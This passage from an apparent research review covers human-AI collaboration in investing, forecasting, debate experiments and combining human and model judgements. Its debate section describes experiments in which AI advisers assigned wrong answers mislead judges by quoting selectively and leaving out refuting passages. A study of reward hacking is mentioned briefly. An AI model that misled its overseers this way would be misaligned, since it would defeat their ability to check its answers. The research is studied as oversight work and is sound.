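A purchase counted as right only if the share rose by more than 0.55%, and a sale only if it fell by more than 0.50%. The chance level is therefore not necessarily 50%, even though each trade is a bet on a rise or a fall. Suppose that on a typical day 40% of shares rise enough, 35% fall enough and 25% do neither. Someone who picks shares at random will be right 40% of the time when buying and 35% when selling. On a day when the whole market jumps, random purchases might be right 70% of the time.

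The investors also chose which shares to trade, so a digest could raise their accuracy just by prompting different trades. They averaged 2.69 purchases and 1.36 sales a day with the journalists' morning text, and 2.17 purchases and only 0.56 sales with GPT-4o's digests about active shares. If half of all shares had risen enough in that period and a quarter had fallen enough, random picks in these proportions would have scored about 42% and 45%, an apparent improvement of 3 points due only to the higher share of purchases.

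Three people making three or four trades a day make too few trades to show which digest is better. Someone who traded at the average rate for thirty days would make about 120 trades with the journalists' briefs and 80 with GPT-4o's briefs about active shares. Even if every trade were independent, that person's margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, while the improvements in the morning task ranged from 3 to 15 points. The trades are not independent, because most shares rise and fall with the market. One investor's 75% with closing reports stands out, but the paper doesn't say how many trades it is based on.

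The investors were warned in the instructions that several digests might describe the same day, so they could have used information from one digest when reading another. The sample digest in the paper appears to describe events from mid-2020. If the other digests come from the same period, GPT-4o's training data may have included what happened next, and the investors may have remembered that shares recovered strongly that year.

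The paper reports no test of teams of people and models. Every accuracy figure is for a single person or a single model, so the study provides no evidence for the abstract's claim that richer commentaries allow such teams to do significantly better than either alone.

The paper also proposes using language models as standard test readers, because their decisions are easier to reproduce than people's. Its own results are a reason for caution, since all three models did best with the journalists' closing reports, but two of the three people did worst with them. Choosing a closing report for these investors by the models' results would have meant picking the wrong one.

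### How condensing shifts a judgement

The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' June 2026 study of company filings and earnings calls. In that study, summaries changed the judgements of two language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, so we don't know how often a summary would change a person's decision.

The method of condensing mattered a great deal, even when the results were about the same length. One method, which deletes the words that a small language model scores as least informative, changed the judgement for 49.8% of the quarterly reports and 59.7% of the calls, about twice as often as ordinary summaries did. The words that a word-predicting model scores as informative can be quite different from the ones an investor needs.

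Lee and colleagues also compared four models as summarisers and found that some made judgements of particular companies more pessimistic, while others made them more optimistic. Someone who reads only one model's digests might therefore pick up its slant without noticing, because every sentence in a slanted digest can still be accurate.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues have two models summarise the same document. An AI agent then finds where the summaries differ, searches the original for the relevant passages and picks the summary that the original supports better. This reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 19.5% for the reports and from 24.9% to 19.9% for the calls, still well above the share that changed when the models reread the original. Letting the agent rewrite the summaries tended to worsen the results in early trials, so they allowed it only to choose between them.

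### An assistant that also gives forecasts

A digest leaves the reader to make the forecast, but a chatbot can help with any part of it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of help with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, the participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December, and the number of commercial flights on 31 December.

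Every participant had a chatbot and had to send it at least one message. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo without internet access. Schoenegger and colleagues instructed one group's chatbot to follow the habits of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. For example, it was to start from how often similar events had happened before. They told the other group's chatbot to be overconfident and to neglect such base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

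To make errors comparable across questions, Schoenegger and colleagues divided each person's error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The average scaled error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). Both reductions were statistically significant, but the difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo groups was not (p = 0.39).

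One question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large influence on that comparison. People with the careful assistant did slightly worse on it than the control group. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

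The deliberately bad, overconfident assistant helped people a lot, even though its own forecasts were worse than the careful assistant's. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the careful one was closer on all six questions, often by a wide margin. For the number of flights, the careful assistant was about 4% too low and the overconfident one was 46% too high. Yet people who used the overconfident assistant had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.15 for those with the careful assistant and 0.39 for the control group.

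The likely explanation is that many people had no idea how large the number should be. Participants could enter any number, and Schoenegger and colleagues had to trim extreme errors because the groups sometimes differed by up to three orders of magnitude. If everyone with the overconfident assistant had copied a forecast that was 46% too high, their score of 0.03 would mean that the control group's errors had a standard deviation of about 15 times the true number of flights. When errors are that large, an assistant that gets the order of magnitude right helps a lot, even if its forecast is poor.

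This experiment can't separate the effect of seeing evidence from the effect of seeing the model's answer. Participants could use GPT-4-Turbo to explain what affects an exchange rate, supply past figures, criticise their reasoning or simply give a forecast. The control assistant was a weaker model and also refused to forecast. So the gain could have come from better background information, a forecast to copy, or both. Separating these effects would require giving one group a strong model that supplies only evidence and another group the same model's forecast without the evidence.

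### Forecasting against a prediction market

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, examined how people work with an AI assistant. The forecasting questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The main pilot had 26 teams of three, of which 12 worked without AI and 14 could use one of four language models. Team members worked together on ten questions but entered separate forecasts.

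Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The table shows their Brier scores on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| With AI: mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI: used it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI: reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone (average) | – | 0.055 |
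| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Ming concludes that the benefit of AI depends on the person. The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model did better than any of the four models alone. They also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's points of view. The nine who used the model to check an earlier guess did worse than they would have by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

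These comparisons can't show that one way of using AI causes better forecasts, because Ming did not assign people to the three styles. The curious people who argued with the model might have forecast well anyway. Each of the small groups had only nine people, who could have come from as few as three teams. Ming calls the results preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who did not doesn't depend on this sorting. Ming doesn't report the overall average with AI, but the group averages imply a Brier score of about 0.136. That is only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without AI, and much worse than the 0.055 that the models averaged alone.

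Some of the numbers are also puzzling. People who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, although even the weakest model scored 0.071 alone, so they can't have copied it very closely. Ming excluded one participant with a score of −0.005, but a mean of squared errors cannot be negative, so that score must be a recording or calculation error.

The scores of the people without AI are also suspiciously similar. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.009. A forecaster who always gives one answer 70% and favors the right answer six times in seven would average 0.147 in the long run, but over ten questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.044. Ming acknowledges that the variation is low but doesn't explain it.

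Participants may also have seen Polymarket's prices. Ming doesn't say whether they could look them up, and anyone who copied the prices would have scored about 0.035, close to the best group's score. The planned replication will fix the time of each forecast relative to the state of the market.

A smaller part of the pilot separates reasoning help from shown answers more directly, because another 30 people used a weak model that Ming had adapted to ask questions and withhold answers. Ming sorted them in the same way, and those she classed as likely to adopt an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that their counterparts in the main pilot had gained from the answer itself. The nine people who reasoned back and forth scored 0.042. But the model asked questions instead of presenting selected evidence, and the group was separate from the main pilot, so this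 is only a hint about what a good digest without a forecast might do.

### Whether models' mistakes spread to people

If many forecasters consult the same model, they may all make the same mistakes. This matters because averaging forecasts works best when people's errors differ and partly cancel. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their assistants made the group's combined forecast worse, but they tested only six questions.

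Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. He put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the models' errors vary equally, averaging all three gives an error variance only about 15% lower than using one model. With a correlation of 0.2, which Spiro says is typical of human forecasters, it would be about 53% lower.

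But a high correlation can arise without a shared bias, because every forecaster faces the same outcome. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (coded 0 or 1), so two people who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have never met or read the same article. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect caution about events that were hard to predict.

Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors by examining 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. For every 10 percentage points between the models' forecast and the community's, the community's forecast moved 0.23 points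 towards the models' (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73).

Spiro calculates that the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size. A more serious problem is that the later forecasts are the first recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and nobody could have consulted GPT-4o or the other two models. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who use today's models every day. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the 568 questions, about half that of the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot.

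### AI against expert forecasters

Models have improved a lot since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's own test. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

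The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI system had done before. The test for equal overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equality but doesn't prove it. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance before several models make forecasts. The filtered information is AI-selected evidence. Giving people the evidence from such a system without its forecast would directly test whether the evidence helps them, but none of the studies in this section did this.

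Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are strong. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment also argues that many of the market questions resemble data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

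The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another objection is that AI systems may copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the market price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it, just as Lai and Tan's participants would have done better to copy the classifier.

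Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price the forecaster had been shown, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest, with scores of 75.6 and 76.6. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so their score also reflects what they added to an answer they were given. Their score is based on only 57 market questions.

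More recently, Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with AI systems, or bots. Each season, a team of ten professionals with strong records on the site answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead for the professionals means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%.

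The bots trailed the pros by 9 to 20 points in four seasons between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and 0.26 points that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer difference was not significant (p = 0.935), and the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Either team could therefore have a modest real advantage, but a gap as large as in 2025 is very unlikely.

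These results weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments. In July, it cited Metaculus's statement that the professionals had led by a large margin in every quarterly contest. That fairly described the earlier seasons, but not spring or summer 2026.

The best human forecasters still beat bots in some comparisons. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

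Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

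The best AI systems now forecast about as well as experts on the kinds of questions in these contests. They may do worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that specialists still expect the best superforecasters to outperform AI on them.

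Good Judgment uses AI in its work, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests don't test that proposal, because they score people and AI systems against each other. The proposal's success would also depend on the method for merging the two forecasts.

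## Controlled experiments: AI advocates who choose quotations for a judge

In some experiments, unlike those with DecSum and the market digests, a model must lead a judge to an assigned answer, which may be wrong. The judge can't read the underlying text and sees only the quotations and arguments the model chooses. Much of this research comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

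The judges in most of these experiments are weak because they lack the text, where a careful reader would usually find the answer. One good quotation can settle a question about a story. People who compare restaurants are trying to predict a later rating that no early review contains, so a quotation from a review is at most a clue. High accuracy in these experiments therefore doesn't mean that advocates would help people forecast.

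The risk of one-sided selection does carry over. An advocate for IHOP could quote only the praise for the pancakes and the football, and every quotation would be genuine. An opponent could add the complaint about cold soup, but the reader would still have to decide how much one bad meal matters. DecSum's readers often saw praise and complaints side by side, and they did little better than guessing.

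### Sentences that support any answer

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built programs that select sentences to support an assigned answer. They used two collections of reading exams for Chinese students of English. RACE has written passages and four options per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three options.

The researchers first trained a model to answer the questions. The advocate for answer i then picked the sentence s that maximised p(i | s, q, A), the model's probability for answer i given only that sentence, the question q and the options A. Some advocates tried every sentence, while others learned to predict each sentence's effect. Neither kind needed the correct answer to choose a sentence. In one dialogue about the future, the advocate for each of the three options found a sentence that made the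 model over 99% confident in that option.

People were harder to sway, but the sentences still affected them. On RACE, people who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. When the most persuasive advocate argued for the right answer, one sentence it quoted from the passage raised the share choosing that answer to 74.6%. When it argued for a wrong answer, its quotation nearly doubled the share choosing that answer, to 31.1%. Sentences that people had picked for the same purpose worked about as well in both directions.

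Perez and colleagues also had the advocates compete, each choosing a sentence to support its own answer. On RACE, readers saw an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2. They scored 73.2% with the best advocates, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage.

It is less clear that competition was responsible. On RACE, readers scored 69.7% with sentences that a simple program had chosen for their similarity to the question, without considering the possible answers. Five of the eight kinds of advocate beat that score, and only three beat the equivalent score on DREAM. Much of the benefit seems to come from finding relevant sentences, which doesn't require an advocate.

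The advocates' skill at supporting wrong answers also affected readers' accuracy. On DREAM, readers scored 83.8% with sentences chosen to convince a smaller version of BERT, but 75.0% with sentences chosen to convince a larger, more accurate version. The advocates trying to convince the larger version were better at making wrong answers look right and slightly worse at supporting right ones.

### One adviser or two

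*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the single sentence with a conversation. Their models have long been surpassed, but their designs remain standard. Both used hard questions about science fiction stories of roughly 6,000–7,000 tokens. The judge had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one without reading the story.

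When there is one adviser, the experiment assigns it the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. The adviser argues for its assigned answer with quotations from the story. The judge can ask questions, which the adviser answers with more arguments and quotations. After several rounds, the judge states how likely each answer is.

When there are two advisers, each argues for a different answer. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and in later rounds they can criticise each other and quote passages the other left out. Both studies gave a pair of advisers the same total space per round as a single adviser, so a pair couldn't do better just by supplying more text.

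In both studies, software checked the quotations against the story and showed the judge which ones matched exactly by marking them as genuine. Khan and colleagues also told judges to trust only verified quotations. The check stops advisers from inventing passages, but it can't show whether the next paragraph of the story changes the meaning.

| Advisers | Without help | One adviser | Two advisers |
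|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

All the judges in the table were people. Michael and colleagues didn't measure unaided accuracy, but in 91% of the debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues measured it on 24 questions outside the 47 in their main test, so the gain from 60% is approximate. With two advisers, their judges reached 88%, close to the 89% that earlier research found for people who could read the stories, but Khan and colleagues' questions were probably easier.

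The difference between one and two human advisers, most of them from New York University's debate team, was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). There was no detectable difference with GPT-4 as the adviser, perhaps because it performed poorly. In debates, it quoted 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 for people, and 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted. Judges were right more often when a lone GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), apparently because its false claims were easy to spot.

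Khan and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and worked harder to make it persuasive. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the program kept the one that a model rated most convincing. This time, two advisers helped people significantly more than one did.

Judges could end up overconfident even when a single adviser raised their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges with one human adviser averaged −1.24, despite being right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of that low score, so confident mistakes must also have lowered the average. With two human advisers, the average was −0.89.

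### Passages the judge never sees

An adviser with a wrong answer can mislead the judge without quoting anything false. Michael and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 wrong judgements with one human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the mistakes with one AI adviser. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would refute it.

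Questions often failed to bring out the missing passages. If an adviser offers no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether the adviser left some out or none exists. A judge who knows the subject might notice an omission, but one whose initial accuracy is near chance has little reason to suspect one.

Khan and colleagues tested how advisers' persuasiveness affects the accuracy of a model acting as judge. They made the advisers more persuasive by having them choose the most persuasive of a growing number of drafts. As single advisers became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because choosing among drafts improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. With two opposed advisers, the judge became more accurate as they became more persuasive.

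This supports the main argument for adding an opponent, which is that an opponent has a reason to find and quote whatever the first adviser left out. A passage that refutes the first adviser is also hard to dismiss when software has confirmed that it is in the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggests that training against an opponent may improve advisers even when they have no chance to reply. It compared advisers trained this way with advisers trained alone. In one version of the test, a model judge saw only one statement for each answer in both cases, and was still more accurate with the advisers trained against an opponent.

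However, an opponent can only supply a passage it finds. Khan and colleagues blamed 67% of the mistakes people made with two AI advisers on poor use of evidence by the adviser with the right answer. Often that adviser left out a quotation from the story that would have settled the question. For human advisers, the figure was 46%, or 11 of 24 mistakes.

Two earlier experiments found no benefit from reading arguments for both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers who saw both arguments but not the full text did not become more accurate. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and got the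 same result. The later experiments may have succeeded with human judges because they allowed more rounds, although when Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with model judges, the best results came after only one or two.

Whether an opponent helps may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a model judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. This judge did better when the first adviser could respond to its opponent's criticism, but early tests with a normal judge showed no such benefit. The weakened judge still did worse than the normal one when both saw a single exchange.

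*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that an opponent helps when it is better than the judge at recognising right answers. Its results fit this idea, but in the relevant test the opponent and the judge were versions of the same model, so they differed little in skill.

### Quotations without arguments

The experiments above combine selected evidence with an adviser's own claims, and the judge always knows which answer the adviser supports. Khan and colleagues tested the evidence and the claims separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as both adviser and judge. The judge was most accurate when advisers could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. This held with one adviser and with two.

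Advisers defending the wrong answer evidently needed their own words more than advisers defending the right answer. A quotation limits what an adviser can claim about a story, but an argument can explain away an awkward quotation. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in the main tests because they make the exchange more natural for people to read. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

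People may not respond to bare quotations as the model did, because they may not see why a passage matters. The advantage of quotations is also likely to be smaller in forecasting, because an advocate for either restaurant could nearly always find a genuine cue in its favour, as in the ten-cue example. Checking the quotation would confirm that the cue was in the reviews, but not that it predicted anything.

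### Claims that people can judge from memory

More recent studies test advisers on factual claims, without hiding a text that contains the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, then discussed them with one or two GPT-4o advisers that cited sources, and judged them again.

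Two advisers raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one adviser, assigned at random to the right or the wrong side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. This change was small because two large effects nearly cancelled out. If we combine the groups that Rahman and colleagues report separately, advisers with the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while advisers with the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges could tell them apart somewhat, agreeing with 84% of the right advisers and 63% of the wrong ones, but not well enough to make a random adviser useful.

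The judges' confidence was also less accurate with one adviser than with two. Their final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 with one adviser and 0.231 with two. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges with two advisers did only slightly better than that, and judges with one did worse.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a much newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. They had 507 people judge pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. People who read a debate between two advisers went from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). People with one adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

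The first gain probably overstates the effect. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and if part of that was bad luck, people would have improved just by guessing again. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with others. Together, the three groups (92, 127 and 105 people, inferred from the reported percentages) went from about 48% to 59%, a more believable gain of about 10 points. Their combined final score is also about 10 points higher than the score of people with one adviser, but because only about 80 people had one adviser, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time.

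Carro and colleagues found mixed results when models were the judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Model judges in the 2024 experiment improved much more, from 48% without help to 76% with two advisers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The 2024 models were judging questions about a story they couldn't see, whereas the newer ones had probably learned many of the scientific facts in training.

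### How often the single adviser is wrong

In all four of these experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes the comparison with two opposed advisers even. The advantage of two advisers depends on this design choice. Ordinary AI systems usually try to give the right answer, and on many questions they are right much more than half the time.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges reached 70.1% accuracy with two advisers. If judges always responded to right and wrong advisers as they did in that experiment, a single adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%. A single adviser would match two if it were right about 70% of the time. Judges who knew that their adviser was usually right would probably follow it more often, which would lower that break-even point.

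*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges in which several ways of structuring the help brought no overall gain. According to the paper, there is no known published test in which a structured method beat letting people freely consult a modern frontier model. The 2026 study isn't such a test, because its single adviser also had to defend an assigned answer.

Two opposed advisers are therefore most useful as protection against an adviser that is often wrong or tries to mislead. A judge whose accuracy is near chance can't easily tell from the conversation whether they need that protection, but they could learn this from a record of the adviser's accuracy on similar questions.

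## Pooled studies and combination rules: whether a near-chance person adds to a stronger model

In most experiments so far, a person makes the final decision after getting help from a model. If the model alone is much more accurate than the person, it isn't obvious that the person should have the last word, or any part in the decision.

### What pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone. They used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

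On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

This average combines two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies relative ability as the decisive factor. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). People near chance who work with a good model are in the second situation. The type of task also mattered, with losses in decision-making and gains in content creation.

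The evidence doesn't clearly show that newer AI makes a better partner. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger follow-up that shares authors with the Vaccaro analysis, found a loss again. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 across 171 results (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The earlier loss of 0.23 lies within that interval, so the loss has not clearly grown or shrunk.

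Only those 171 results, about 9% of the total, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helps people but not whether the people were needed.

The results also vary a lot, and in the follow-up about 94% of the variation in how the combination compares with the better of the person and the AI reflects real differences between experiments, not chance. The average therefore predicts the result for any particular task poorly. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination when the person and the AI are about equally good, because the one that scores higher in an experiment is partly luckier, which sets the standard slightly too high. This bias hardly matters when the model leads by 30 points, as it did with the restaurants.

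### How much a near-chance answer weighs

The restaurant experiment shows why a weak judge has so little to add. Readers of DecSum's sentences were right on 54.7% of the pairs, and the model was right on 85.5%. Suppose that their errors are independent, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that neither the person nor the model says how confident they are. The best way to combine the two answers is to give each a weight equal to its log odds:

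weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of being right and ln is the natural logarithm. The person's weight is ln(0.547 / 0.453), or 0.19, and the model's is ln(0.855 / 0.145), or 1.77. If the two agree, their weights add up to 1.96, which corresponds to an 87.7% probability that their shared answer is right. If they disagree, subtracting the person's weight from the model's leaves 1.59, which corresponds to an 83.0% probability that the model's answer is right.

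The model's answer is the better choice in both cases, so the person should never overturn it. Combining the two answers perfectly would give the right answer on 85.5% of the pairs, the same as using the model alone. The person's answer is useful only for adjusting the stated probability. This would improve the expected Brier score very slightly, from 0.1240 to 0.1234, and the person would have to read about every pair.

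Ten independent readers who all disagreed with the model would outweigh it, since their combined weight (ten times 0.19) is more than the model's 1.77. A majority vote of about 125 such readers would be as accurate as the model. But real readers share many of their errors, as Dooskin's 15 experts did, so the number needed would be much higher, if any number were enough.

For a single reader, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the person's errors are independent of the model's. On 200 pairs, the model gets 171 right and the person about 109. Pairs where both are right or both are wrong add equally to the two totals, so when they disagree, the model must be right about 62 more times than the person. The person can improve on the model only if something distinguishes the disagreements where the person is right from the rest.

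### When a person should overrule the model

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, formalize this. They consider questions with two possible answers and assume that when a person and an AI agree, their shared answer stands. If the AI is more accurate overall, the pair does better than the AI alone exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it, because each overruling either corrects an error or creates one.

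This condition is hard for somebody near chance to meet. In the restaurant example with independent errors, the person is right in only 17% of the disagreements. To be useful, they would have to find a group of disagreements in which they were right more than half the time, and leave the others to the model.

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on data from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from the counts in their paper, covers the cases where the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's and the clinician kept it.

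| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overruled the AI correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflamed lesions in the gut | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

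In the last three studies, the clinicians and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone, but the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. None of the seven studies shows a weaker human judge improving on a stronger AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 68–87% of disagreements with the AI, which suggests that they overruled it too often or on the wrong occasions. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

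### Doubt, outside knowledge and self-knowledge

If a model's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, people could use it to decide when to rely on themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. They saw the right answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could learn how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

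Four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, but the groups differed in how well the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 the confidence is no better than chance at separating them. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with very informative confidence.

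| AI's accuracy | How well confidence separates right from wrong | People before seeing the AI | People after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people were about as accurate as the AI. They beat it by 12 points when its confidence was most informative, although they were less accurate than the AI on their own. The fifth group did significantly better than the groups whose AI was more accurate but gave less informative confidence, so an AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will help.

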